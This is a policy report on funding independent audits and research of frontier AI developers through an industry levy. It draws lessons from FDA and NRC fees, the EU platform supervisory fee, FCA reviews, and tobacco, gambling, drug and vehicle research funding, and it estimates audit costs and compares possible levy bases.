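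A company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug. Most of the FDA's fees come from products on the market, but the total is set in advance, so approving more drugs mainly lowers the fee for each product instead of raising the agency's revenue. An AI levy that charged for every released model would need a similar rule, or its auditors would earn more when they approved more models.

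Drug companies have instead gained influence over how the FDA works. The law authorizing the fees they pay expires every five years, and before each renewal FDA officials negotiate with the industry over deadlines and spending. Congress then usually passes most of what they agree on. If the law lapsed, the FDA would have to lay off many of its reviewers, so it can't easily refuse a deal. The current version expires in September 2027.

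The industry mainly negotiated for faster decisions. The FDA now aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six. For genuinely new drugs, those periods start two months after the application arrives. The FDA can meet the deadline by either approving or refusing a drug.

Companies also gained some influence over how the fees were spent. For the first ten years, the FDA could spend them only on reviewing drugs, not on monitoring drugs for harm once they were on sale. Congress loosened this rule in 2002 and removed it in 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx was withdrawn over heart attacks and strokes. An AI levy could leave a similar gap if the law reserved the money for tests before release, because many failures appear only when people use a model.

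### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that the FDA approved an unusually high number of drugs in the last two months before a deadline. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for these drugs as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious, were 4.4 times as high.

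Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to nearly 28. FDA staff replied that some of the data were wrong and that the result didn't hold up after they corrected the errors. Carpenter and his colleagues revised their data and maintained that there was a link. A longer study in 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

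Late approvals may be riskier only because reviewers approve the easy drugs early and argue about the doubtful ones until the last moment. But critics worry that deadlines push reviewers to approve doubtful drugs they would otherwise have studied further.

The evidence on the programme as a whole is more favourable. In 2002 the General Accounting Office found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had risen only from 3.1% in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% in the eight years after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

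Faster reviews also got useful drugs to patients sooner. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that this saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Its deliberately pessimistic estimate of the harm, based on drugs submitted under the early fee programme and later withdrawn for safety, was about 56,000 years of life lost. This excludes harm from drugs that stayed on the market, but the estimated benefit would outweigh the total harm even if those drugs added quite a lot to it.

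These findings are compatible. The money let the FDA hire more reviewers, which could make reviews faster without making them worse, while the deadlines may have caused some bad last-minute decisions. A legislature could copy the fees without the deadlines, but AI developers would ask for deadlines because they release new models every few months and a late audit would be expensive.

The pressure on inspectors to rush also depends on what happens when they miss a deadline. If the FDA is late, the company still can't sell the drug. Under the American AI framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, a developer could release its model if the auditor was late, so auditors would have much more reason to rush than FDA reviewers do.

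### Inspectors inside nuclear plants

Since 1990, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has recovered most of its budget from the companies it regulates. A 2019 law requires it to recover nearly all of its budget, apart from the cost of certain excluded activities, which taxpayers fund. In recent years it has recovered a little over $800 million a year out of a budget of around $950 million.

A company pays the NRC by the hour for work on its own plant, such as inspections and licence reviews. The hourly rate was $318 in fiscal year 2025. The company also pays a yearly fee, recently around $5 million for each working reactor, which covers research, rule-writing and other work that the NRC can't attribute to any one plant.

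Much of the NRC's cost stays the same when a reactor closes, so the owners of the remaining reactors pay a higher yearly fee. The industry complained, and the 2019 law capped the fee. A 2024 law cut the hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors by more than half, to $148.

In May 2025 President Trump went further and ordered the NRC to set firm deadlines for licensing decisions, enforced by caps on the hourly fees it could recover. A slow review would then cost the regulator money. Some limit is defensible, because hourly billing gives a regulator a reason to work slowly, but this one also penalises the NRC for taking longer over a difficult safety question.

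The NRC's resident inspectors are a common model for embedded evaluators in AI companies. The programme began in the late 1970s, and the NRC expanded it after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Each nuclear site normally has at least two resident inspectors, who work there every day, walking around the plant, reading its records and watching its staff. Specialists visit for inspections that need more expertise.

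Nuclear plants pay for the inspectors stationed at their sites but have no control over them. The inspectors are government employees, and the plants pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rather than the inspectors themselves. The NRC chooses the inspectors, who can normally stay at one site for no more than seven years and can't own shares in the companies they inspect.

NRC rules also require the plant to give inspectors:

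- immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees, once they have identified themselves and followed the plant's entry procedures;
- office space, rent-free;
- the freedom to arrive unannounced, since plant staff can't warn each other that an inspector is coming.

OpenAI also gave Transluce desks, but it kept the right to approve each team member and to refuse requests for more access. A nuclear plant that did the same to the NRC's inspectors would be breaking the law, since they work there on the government's terms. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed in other sectors had some way to get confidential information. Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding evaluators on the companies' terms will make evaluation serve developers rather than the people who use or live with their products.

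This system still failed badly at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In early 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the radioactive coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the site.

NRC staff had suspected cracks in the lid the previous autumn. They drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December 2001, but the NRC let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's financial losses.

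The fee can't explain the delay in shutting down, because the owner would have owed the same yearly fee during a shutdown. Officials sympathised with the company, perhaps because they dealt with it all the time and expected criticism if the shutdown turned out to be unnecessary. An embedded AI evaluator could come to feel the same way after a year of working alongside the developer's staff, regardless of who paid the evaluator's salary. The NRC rotates its inspectors partly for this reason, but its managers were the ones who delayed the shutdown.

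### Europe's fee on the largest platforms

Under Article 43 of the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges the largest online platforms and search engines a yearly fee for supervising them. The fee raised €45 million for 2024 and €58.2 million for 2025, according to PYMNTS (2025). At the end of 2025, the Commission charged €54.8 million for 2026.

The Commission estimates what supervision will cost the following year and divides the total among the platforms, mainly by their number of monthly users in the EU. No company's fee can exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year, so a company that earned €10 billion would pay at most €5 million.

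A company that made a loss pays nothing, because its cap is zero. The Commission can divide its share among the others. Suppose three platforms have 100 million, 100 million and 50 million users, and supervision costs €10 million. They would pay €4 million, €4 million and €2 million. If the second made a loss, the Commission could split its €4 million between the other two, which would pay about €6.7 million and €3.3 million if neither hit its cap.

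CCIA Europe (2023), the European arm of the technology trade group, objected to this before the rule took effect, arguing that a company's fee would no longer match its number of users. Meta later complained that some companies paid nothing even if they had many users or needed a lot of supervision. Amazon, for example, lost $2.7 billion in 2022, so its cap for the first year's fee should have been zero.

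ChatGPT came under the European Commission's direct supervision in August 2026 after declaring 159.1 million users in the EU (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). If OpenAI makes a loss for the year, companies such as Google and Meta will pay for ChatGPT's supervision.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists what the fee paid for in 2025. Staff cost €21.2 million, enough for about 138 full-time equivalents. Another €9.6 million went on outside expertise. More than half of that went to the EU's intellectual property office, and only €1 million to the Commission's own centre for studying algorithms. The rest paid mostly for computer systems and contractors. These figures exclude the platforms' compulsory audits, which the platforms pay for themselves.

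The Commission spent €42.6 million of the €58.2 million it had charged for the year, because it hired people later and spent less on outside help and systems than planned. It will take into account the €15.7 million surplus when it estimates its costs for 2027. A new AI fund would probably overcharge in its first years too, since it would be recruiting scarce experts before it had a reputation or settled methods. It would need a rule for surpluses, or companies would have good reason to complain.

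Charging platforms for their own oversight doesn't seem to have made the European Commission reluctant to enforce the Digital Services Act. By the end of 2025 it had opened 19 formal proceedings under the act, and that December it fined X €120 million, more than twice the fees it charged all platforms combined that year. We don't know whether it would have been stricter if taxpayers had funded the oversight.

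### Why a court annulled the fee

Platforms have resisted the fee through the courts rather than the Commission's budget process. Meta and TikTok challenged their bills for 2023 and won in September 2025, but on a procedural point (EU General Court, *TikTok Technology v Commission*, 2025).

To split the fee fairly, the Commission had to count each platform's users. The platforms had reported their own figures, but they had used different methods, and some claimed confidentiality. The Commission instead took data from two market research companies, SensorTower and Similarweb, and applied one method to all the platforms. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the platforms' own figures.

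The court accepted that the Commission could use a common method and had good reason to. But the Commission had put the method in an annex to each company's bill. The court annulled the bills because it held that the method belonged in a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block before they take effect.

The platforms didn't get their money back. The court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and worried that refunds could leave the Commission unable to do its job. It kept the bills in force until the Commission fixed the problem, which it must do within 12 months of the judgment becoming final. The Commission appealed in November 2025 (Brandstätter, 2025, *Meta, TikTok facing EU Commission appeal against supervisory fee court ruling*), so the 12 months have presumably not begun.

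A new method doesn't seem to have replaced the old one yet. In May 2025, before it lost the case, the Commission said it would propose changing the fee rule by the end of June (Newman, 2025, *Platforms to see EU Digital Services Act 'supervisory' fee rule change*). But its March 2026 report still cites the original 2023 rules as the basis for the fees. The act also lets the Commission adopt general rules on how platforms count users, but it had not done so by November 2026 (Legal 500, 2026, *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act*).

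According to the same article, the owner of Stripchat, a pornography site, told the Commission in 2023 that the site had about 31 million monthly users in the EU, while the Commission put the figure at about 62 million. The owner later revised its count to 37 million. The threshold for the Commission's direct supervision is 45 million, so the choice of counting method decided whether the site came under it.

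By March 2026, the number of lawsuits over the fees had grown to eleven, brought by Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat's owner. The companies also object to calculating profit across a whole corporate group, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). The fee has been hard to defend, but collecting it has been easy, and every company paid its 2025 bill on time. A legislature could avoid some of these disputes by writing the full formula into the law that creates a levy.

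### When the regulator orders a review and the firm gets the bill

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has a more targeted power under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. It can order an outside review of a bank, insurer or other financial firm that worries it, and the firm has to pay. The reviewer, which the law calls a "skilled person", is usually an accounting firm, law firm or consultancy.

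The firm can hire a reviewer that the FCA has approved or, since 2013, the FCA can hire one itself and bill the firm. In both cases the FCA decides what the review covers and receives the report, and the firm's service providers must help the reviewer.

The firm pays the actual cost of the review rather than an amount set by a formula. That cost can range from tens of thousands of pounds to several million. The FCA typically orders a few dozen reviews a year, at a total cost in the tens of millions. It funds its general running costs, about £780 million in 2025/26, through separate yearly fees on all the firms it regulates.

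Of the five arrangements, this comes closest to paying independent AI auditors, because private experts do the work and the regulator can choose them. Unlike with a pooled fund, a firm pays only when the FCA has doubts about it. This saves money for well-behaved firms but provides no steady income for training reviewers or developing tests. Accountants and consultants can manage without that income because they have plenty of other clients, but a small nonprofit that evaluates AI probably couldn't.

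The large firms that carry out these reviews can also have conflicts of interest, because they sell advice to banks, much as Andersen did to Enron. When a bank hires the reviewer, the FCA has to check for such conflicts before approving the choice.

In 2014 the FCA ordered a review of how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The consultancy Promontory carried it out and found widespread mistreatment. Promontory had also reported on another bank, Standard Chartered, but in that case the bank had hired it. In 2015 New York's financial regulator accused Promontory of softening those reports at the request of the bank or its lawyers, and Promontory paid $15 million to settle. Two cases prove little, but the difference is what we would expect if consultants are more lenient toward the banks that hire them.

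The Royal Bank of Scotland review also had less effect than its findings warranted. The FCA received it in 2016 and published only a summary, partly because the law restricts publishing confidential information. A parliamentary committee released the full report in February 2018. That July, the FCA said it couldn't discipline the bank because most of the lending was outside the FCA's powers.

Reviewers who charge by the hour may also do more work than is needed. In 2011 American regulators ordered 14 mortgage companies to hire consultants to look for wrongful foreclosures. By early 2013 the consultants had cost the companies around $2 billion, and borrowers had received almost nothing. The regulators stopped most of the reviews and had the companies pay borrowers directly. The consultants had little reason to finish, because their clients couldn't refuse to pay. An AI fund that paid auditors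 by the hour from a compulsory levy could have the same problem.

### When did paying give firms influence?

| Charge | Who picks the inspector | Who decides the amount | How payers can push back |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB support fee | The board picks inspectors; companies pick their own auditors | The board, with yearly SEC approval | Lobby the SEC or Congress |
| FDA drug fees | FDA | Congress, every five years, after talks with industry | Bargain over deadlines and spending |
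| NRC fees | NRC | Congress sets the share of costs; the NRC sets the rates | Lobby for caps and discounts |
| EU platform fee | European Commission | The Commission, from its estimated costs | Sue over the formula |
| FCA skilled-person reviews | The firm, with FCA approval, or the FCA | The cost of the review | Choose the reviewer, if the firm does the hiring |

Firms gained the most influence where the charge expired regularly and the regulator needed their help to renew it. Drug companies have had a say in the FDA's deadlines since 1992 because the FDA needs the law authorizing their fees to be renewed. The European platform fee has no expiry date, so the platforms had to challenge it in court. A permanent AI levy would be harder to correct if it were set too high, but Congress could review it periodically without making the next year's audits depend on the outcome.

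It also mattered whether payers could choose who examined them. An FDA applicant can't pick its reviewer and a nuclear plant can't pick its inspector, though both pay for the work. Public companies can pick the accountants who audit them, which is why the PCAOB has to check those accountants.

Industry money gave these bodies little protection from politicians. The SEC shrank the PCAOB even though this saved taxpayers nothing, and President Trump used fees to put pressure on the NRC. When the government cut about 3,500 FDA jobs in 2025, it said it would spare drug reviewers, but the fees did not guarantee this. If the same officials control an AI fund's budget, appoint its managers and can dismiss them, a company that dislikes its auditors only needs to persuade those officials.

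The number of payers may be the hardest of these conditions to reproduce. Thousands of companies share the PCAOB's fee, so losing one would barely affect the board's budget. Nuclear plants are fewer, and after each closure the owners of the remaining plants have pressed harder for fee relief. A levy on frontier developers would have perhaps half a dozen large payers. Any of them could sue over its share or threaten to move work abroad, and losing even one would noticeably reduce the fund's revenue.

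## What happened when levies on an industry paid for outside research?

Most of the charges described so far fund regulators' own work. Auditors also depend on open research into how to test models and what harm they cause, and a levy on AI firms could pay universities and nonprofits to do it. Tobacco, gambling, drug and car companies have paid for outside research into the effects of their products, some voluntarily and some because the law required it.

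Industry money can distort research even when every scientist who receives it is honest, because the funder can avoid awkward questions. People may not notice research that was never done, whereas an audit that goes easy on a company at least produces a report they can criticise.

### The tobacco companies' own council

In January 1954, American cigarette companies ran advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, promising to pay for research into smoking and health. Scientists had recently linked smoking to lung cancer and had produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar. The companies set up an organisation, later named the Council for Tobacco Research, which spent roughly $300 million over the next four decades and supported more than 1,000 scientists.

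A board of outside scientists reviewed most applications, and grantees could publish their results. But the Council spent heavily on general questions, such as how cancers develop, and comparatively little on whether cigarettes cause them. In a 1989 survey of scientists with Council grants, more than 90% of those who replied said that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal diseases. The companies were still telling the public that these questions were unsettled, and cited the research they funded as a sign of good faith.

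The companies could also bypass the board. Their lawyers chose some "special projects", partly to find evidence and expert witnesses for lawsuits. The companies funded the Council steadily for as long as they found it useful. The Council closed under their 1998 settlement with the American states, and in 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had used it to help deceive the public about smoking.

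Peer review did little to prevent this, because reviewers can only choose among proposals that fit the funder's programme. An AI developer could similarly pay for excellent research on how models work internally while nobody studied whether its own safeguards failed. The industry-run AI Safety Fund has the same weakness in its design, though its grants have covered at least one subject that is awkward for the industry, scheming by AI agents.

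### A tobacco tax that politicians raided

In November 1988, California's voters passed Proposition 99, which added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes. It reserved 5% of the proceeds for research into tobacco-related disease, roughly $30 million a year at first. Another 20% went to health education, and much of the rest to medical care. Smokers paid most of the tax through higher prices, so the industry bore only part of it.

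The University of California distributes the research money through its Tobacco-Related Disease Research Program, which sets its priorities with advice from a scientific committee. The programme uses reviewers from outside California because the university's own campuses compete for the grants. Tobacco companies have no say, so the programme could pay for work that the Council for Tobacco Research would have been very unlikely to fund, including studies of the industry's marketing and lobbying.

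The program's funding was less secure than its research agenda. California ran short of revenue in the early 1990s, and in 1994 and 1995 the legislature moved research and education money into medical care for the poor. The state's medical association, whose members would provide that care, supported the change, and the tobacco industry also had reasons to welcome it. Health groups sued. Proposition 99 had fixed how the tobacco tax revenue was divided, and the legislature could amend it only by a four-fifths vote and in keeping with its purposes. The courts ruled against the diversions, and the state restored the money starting in 1996.

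It would be easier to divert money from a fund for AI researchers than from one for cancer research, which has more public sympathy. The fund would also be harder to protect at the federal level, because Congress can reserve a levy's proceeds for research but can't stop a later Congress from redirecting them by an ordinary vote. A ballot measure in California, where several frontier developers are based, could give the money stronger protection.

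The programme's income also fell as Californians smoked less. In 2016 voters raised the tax again, by $2 a pack, and gave the programme some of the new money.

### Why Britain gave up on gambling companies' donations

Britain moved from voluntary to compulsory funding for work on gambling harm in April 2025. Before then, the Gambling Commission required the betting and gaming companies it licenses to give money every year to organisations working on the problem. Companies chose the recipients, and because the Commission had no power to set the amount, they could comply by giving a token sum.

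Under the voluntary system, GambleAware, the charity that distributed most of the money, received about £47 million in 2022/23 and spent around £9 million of it on research. But the UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) concluded that many companies weren't paying their fair share, and noted a widespread perception that the industry influenced where the money went. That perception damaged trust in the research, even though the response didn't claim that companies had corrupted particular studies.

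The suspicion also kept researchers away. Britain's public research councils had awarded only about £3 million for gambling research since 2019, and the government thought a shortage of money was not the main reason for the low total. Few academics wanted to work on a subject with low status, so a small number of people produced most of the studies. John McAlaney, a psychologist who studies online gambling, said in Times Higher Education's *Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy* (2025) that he had very good colleagues who wouldn't work in the field because of the risk to their reputations.

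Companies now pay a percentage of their gross gambling yield, which is customers' stakes minus the winnings paid out. The rates vary by type of business, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*.

| Type of business | Levy on the previous year's yield |
|---|---|
| Online operators and gambling software suppliers | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Bingo halls, adult gaming centres and racecourse bookmakers | 0.2% |
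| Family entertainment centres, pool betting and gaming machine suppliers | 0.1% |

Charity lotteries pay 0.1% of what they keep after prizes and good causes. The government considered exempting companies with a yield under £500,000, but about 80% of licence holders would have qualified. It decided to exempt only those who would owe less than £10.

The government wanted the gambling levy to raise £90 million to £100 million a year, based on the cost of comparable services in other areas of health. It admitted that it couldn't calculate precisely how much was needed because the research didn't exist yet. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. About 83% of this came from online and other remote operators, according to *Gambling*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Murray, 2025).

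Half of the money goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. The research share for 2025–26 was £22.1 million, according to Innovate UK's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*. That was more than twice what GambleAware had spent on research three years earlier. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for the public research councils, distributes most of the research money. The Gambling Commission keeps a small part, budgeted at £2.8 million for 2026–27, for questions related to its own rules.

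The companies therefore lost their say over who receives the money, but the argument over what to study continued. In June 2025 UKRI invited bids for a £10 million research centre. It required bidders to work with outside organisations and listed "industry" as one kind of partner. Will Prochaska, who runs the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, complained that some of the research themes suited the companies. He told Times Higher Education that the companies had always been comfortable with studies of what was wrong with individual gamblers, but not with studies of advertising or addictive products.

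UKRI had revised the details of the call seven times by August. It said it didn't require anyone to work with gambling companies and would allow such work only for limited periods and essential purposes. The centre opened in May 2026 under Heather Wardle, of the University of Glasgow. UKRI has also funded reviews of marketing restrictions, sports sponsorship and the industry's part in causing harm, and others on sleep, menstrual change and neurodivergence. At least some of the money is therefore going to research on the industry's conduct, though campaigners may still think it is too little.

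Some academics also wanted UKRI to exclude, for at least three years, anyone who had recently taken money from GambleAware or similar bodies. McAlaney replied that this would rule out nearly every established researcher in the field. UKRI chose to rely on peer review and checks for conflicts of interest instead.

An AI fund would face the same problem in its first year. Even METR and Transluce, which refuse developers' fees, have accepted free computing power or model access. Banning everyone who has accepted such help would leave few experienced applicants. It would be more practical to make applicants disclose it, and to keep people with recent ties to a developer off the panels that write the calls for proposals and choose the grantees.

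Public grant rules can create a different bias, towards older organisations. LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), an opinion article, says officials refused prevention grants to several independent charities over unspecified problems with eligibility or due diligence, but approved older charities that had built up healthy reserves from years of industry funding. This is one side of a dispute, and it concerns prevention rather than research. But many AI evaluators are only a few years old, so a fund that required many years of accounts and large reserves would tend to exclude them.

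The levy should give researchers steadier money than donations did. UKRI expects to spend £20 million to £25 million a year until 2030, long enough to train new researchers. However, the regulations that created the levy don't divide the proceeds. The government chose the 20% share for research and plans to review it by 2030, so it has much less protection than the 5% in Proposition 99.

The change also ended GambleAware, the main charity of the old system. Its trustees decided in July 2025 to close it by the end of March 2026, according to its *Trustees Annual Report* (2025). Philanthropists who fund AI evaluation might similarly stop giving once a levy passed, perhaps a year or more before the levy paid its first grants.

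### Research that drug companies have little reason to fund

Italy has made drug companies fund independent research for much longer. A 2003 law required them to pay 5% of their yearly spending on promotion into a fund at the national medicines agency, AIFA. A 2021 law on rare diseases added two percentage points, so the total is now 7%, according to AIFA's *Self-certification and 7% contribution* (2025).

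Each company declares its own promotional spending and pays the levy by 30 April. The declared spending excludes staff costs, a large omission in an industry that employs many people to visit doctors. A company that promotes its drugs through its own staff can therefore owe less than one that spends the same amount on advertisements and conferences.

The fund pays for studies that a drug company would have little commercial reason to run. AIFA's *Independent clinical research* lists comparisons between medicines, work on rare diseases, and studies of drug safety and appropriate use. A company that already sells a successful drug has little to gain from a trial against a cheaper rival, and it could lose a great deal if the rival turned out to be just as good.

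AIFA sets the themes, and outside experts review the proposals. Researchers at Italian institutions can apply if their study has no commercial purpose. In its first three calls, from 2005 to 2007, the agency approved 151 studies costing about €78 million in total, or roughly €500,000 each. Researchers proposed far more studies than that. Fedaiisf, an association of Italian drug representatives, reported 454 initial proposals in a single year.

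Companies have paid the charge every year, but AIFA hasn't awarded grants every year. Research gets only a share of the fund, which also helps to pay for drugs for patients with rare diseases. AIFA issues calls for proposals "periodically" rather than on a fixed timetable, and researchers waited about four years between the calls of 2012 and 2016. A scientist can't keep a team together that long in the hope of another call. A law creating an AI fund could avoid this by requiring a call every year with a minimum sum.

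AI has equivalents to the trials AIFA funds. A developer might test its own model's safeguards, but it has little reason to pay for a public comparison that could show a competitor's are better. It would also gain little from studying whether people who rely on its chatbot make worse decisions after a year. Auditors would need results like these to know which risks to look for, but a single audit contract is unlikely to fund the research.

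### When a regulator and an industry share the bill

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American nonprofit, shows that a research body funded by voluntary industry money doesn't have to turn out like the Council for Tobacco Research. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers founded HEI in 1980 to study the health effects of air pollution. Half of its core funds come from the EPA and half from 28 makers or sellers of vehicles and engines, according to EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results*. The EPA's half was $25 million for 2015–2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019).

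HEI's sponsors can comment on its five-year research plan, as can scientists and outside organisations. HEI says the sponsors take no part in choosing, supervising or judging the studies. Two committees of independent scientists divide that work. The Research Committee selects studies and oversees them until they finish. The Review Committee, which has different members, then assesses each final report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.

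The division matters because people who chose a study and supervised it for three years will be inclined to think it turned out well. HEI publishes the commentary with the report, so readers who can't judge the statistics get a second opinion. An AI research fund could copy this cheaply, and it would be especially useful because AI developers, nonprofits and academics often publish evaluations without waiting for journal review.

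HEI's best-known work is its reanalysis of the Six Cities study. In 1993, Harvard researchers reported on more than 8,000 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate in the most polluted city was 26% higher than in the least polluted one. The EPA relied heavily on this study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard refused because it had promised participants confidentiality.

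Harvard and the American Cancer Society gave the data to HEI instead. HEI chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician in Ottawa who had not worked on either study. His team first checked the data against the original records and repeated the calculations, then tried other methods and explanations. In 2000 it reported a difference of 28%, where Harvard had found 26%. It also found that pollution seemed to do more harm to people with less education, which the original studies hadn't reported.

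Critics continued to argue about how strict the limits should be, but the reanalysis made the studies much harder to dismiss. The reanalysis worked because both sides trusted HEI with the data. AI developers often say they can't publish test records because the records contain trade secrets or details that would help attackers. A research body like HEI could hold the records in confidence, let an outside team check a disputed safety claim, and publish the result without the records.

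The Health Effects Institute (HEI) still publishes findings that vehicle makers might not like. Its *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a study by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University and colleagues, which found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced the number of babies born too early or with health problems. Local measures to reduce traffic congestion appeared to have had little effect.

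Vehicle makers have kept paying for the research for more than 45 years, although they could stop. The Clean Air Act gave them a legal reason to want good research, since it bars them from using emission controls that create an unreasonable health risk. Their regulator would also set limits with or without the research, and was more likely to accept results it had helped pay for. Without such a regulator, AI developers would have much less reason to keep funding research that might go against them.

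The government's half of the funding may currently be less secure than the companies' half. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) says on its *HEI Sponsors* page that it "typically" receives balanced funding from government and industry, and it lists the EPA's Office of Research and Development among its sponsors. In July 2025 the EPA announced that it would close that office. HEI has nonetheless adopted a research plan that runs to 2030, and in its annual report it thanks sponsors in both government and industry for their continued support. A levy could make the companies' half compulsory, but the arrangement would still depend on a legislature to keep paying the public half.

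### How industry money shapes AI research now

AI companies probably influence academic research more through computing power than through grants. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that academics who need it rely on partnerships with companies, "which shapes what questions get asked". She also writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, though the figure seems to date from about 2020. Her article is an opinion piece and gives no example of researchers dropping a question to please a company.

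In 2021, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They found that more than half of the computer science faculty whose funding they could trace, at four leading North American universities, had received money from big technology companies. This shows that many academics have a financial tie to these companies, but not that it changed their conclusions. Many of them presumably worked on subjects where the companies had no stake in the results.

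Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2023 review which found that evaluations mostly measured what text models could do, and much less often how people interact with them or how they affect society. We would expect this pattern if companies steered the agenda, but it could also arise because capabilities are easier to study. A test of a model's answers might take an afternoon, while a study of its users could take years and need their consent.

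Donors also influence what gets studied. Much of the nonprofit work on AI evaluation depends on philanthropists who worry mainly about catastrophes, so problems such as discrimination by hiring software may get less attention than they deserve. A levy would let someone else set the priorities, but that person could be a minister with strong views. The British and Californian programmes both put a research body between politicians and the grants, which gave some protection against political influence, though politicians still controlled the budget.

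When a fund makes grants to academics and nonprofits studying AI, who writes the call for proposals therefore matters at least as much as who scores the applications. The fund could take suggestions from developers in public, as HEI does from its sponsors, without letting them veto a topic. It could also reserve part of each call for questions that researchers propose themselves, so that the whole field doesn't neglect a topic because one committee overlooked it.

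Grants for AI research would also have to cover computing power, since an academic whose salary comes from the fund still depends on a developer that provides free model use. Public AI grants already meet some of this need. Researchers could still do less with a grant in AI than in medicine. A researcher with an AIFA grant can obtain two approved drugs and compare them in patients, even if the manufacturers object. But an AI researcher who wants to study an unreleased model, or the training data behind a released one, faces the same access problem as an auditor.

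## How would a levy on AI firms be set, and what would it raise?

A levy of between 0.1% and 0.2% of the revenue of just two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, would probably pay for a serious programme of independent audits and research. Choosing the levy base, the quantity that determines each company's bill, is harder because almost every base lets some important developer pay very little.

### What would the auditors cost?

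Nobody seems to have published the full cost of auditing a frontier developer, so an estimate has to start from the budgets of similar organisations. Britain gives its AI Security Institute £66 million a year. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, so its budget is at most £660,000 for each of them, or roughly $900,000 if a pound buys $1.35. That money has to cover computing power and managers as well as technical salaries.

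Suppose a separate team of 20 auditors examines each of six frontier developers all year. At $900,000 per auditor, each audit would cost $18 million a year, and all six would cost $108 million.

That would buy a lot more auditing than anyone does now. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, which involves six people for four months, takes about a tenth as much labour as one of these audits. METR received less than $18 million in contributions for all its work in 2024. The figure is also within the $10 million to $50 million that Koivula and Tlaie expected each company to contribute, which is about what a large American company pays for its financial audit.

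Running standard tests is a small part of the cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2025) reports 21,730 runs of AI agents on nine sets of tasks for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. A newer model working for hours can cost far more, but even a thousand runs at $1,000 each would cost only $1 million. Most of the money pays for people who can design a test, read the results and work out what went wrong.

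Supervising the auditors and funding open research would cost extra. The $100 million a year in the June draft of the federal bill would have covered official testing as well as supervision, so $50 million for supervision alone is a plausible guess. Another $30 million for research would roughly match what Britain plans to spend each year on gambling research. These additions would bring the total to about $190 million a year.

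The number of auditors is the least certain assumption. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture costs around $200 million a year, eleven times the $18 million above. At that price, audits of six developers would cost $1.2 billion a year. Some of Accenture's work is probably testing that Anthropic would otherwise have done itself, so the $1.2 billion is better treated as an upper limit.

### What could a levy charge for?

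| Levy base | How officials would measure it | How a company could pay less | Who pays most | Does it track risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | Company accounts | Label AI sales as something else, or sell through an affiliate | Developers with the most sales | Loosely; it misses models used only inside the company |
| AI capital spending | Accounts, after removing other spending | Rent computing power | Owners of data centres | Poorly |
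| Training computation | Records from developers and cloud companies | Train more efficiently, or train on a larger model's answers | Developers of the largest models | Better than most, but less so as methods improve |
| Tokens sold | Bills and cloud companies' logs | Change how the model splits text, or hide some tokens | Developers with the heaviest use | It tracks how much people use a model |
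| Profit | Tax accounts | Move profits abroad | Established technology companies | No |
| Fixed fee per model | A register of models | Call a new model an update | Small developers, relative to their size | Weakly |
| Fee per hour of audit work | Auditors' time records | Hide changes that need checking | Developers that auditors examine most | Fairly well, if auditors go where the danger is |

Of the possible bases for a levy, revenue is the easiest to measure, because companies already keep audited financial accounts. AI revenue is harder to identify when a company doesn't sell AI separately. Google puts AI answers into a search engine that advertisers pay for, so somebody would have to decide how much of the advertising revenue to count. A developer could also reduce its levy by selling its model cheaply to a sister company outside the levy, which would resell it at full price.

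The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a jobs bill from Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues, would charge the greater of 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, according to Fortune (2026). To limit avoidance, it would also count some transactions with affiliated companies. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar said he used two measures to stop companies from gaming the system by changing definitions. An audit levy could use the same rule at a much lower rate.

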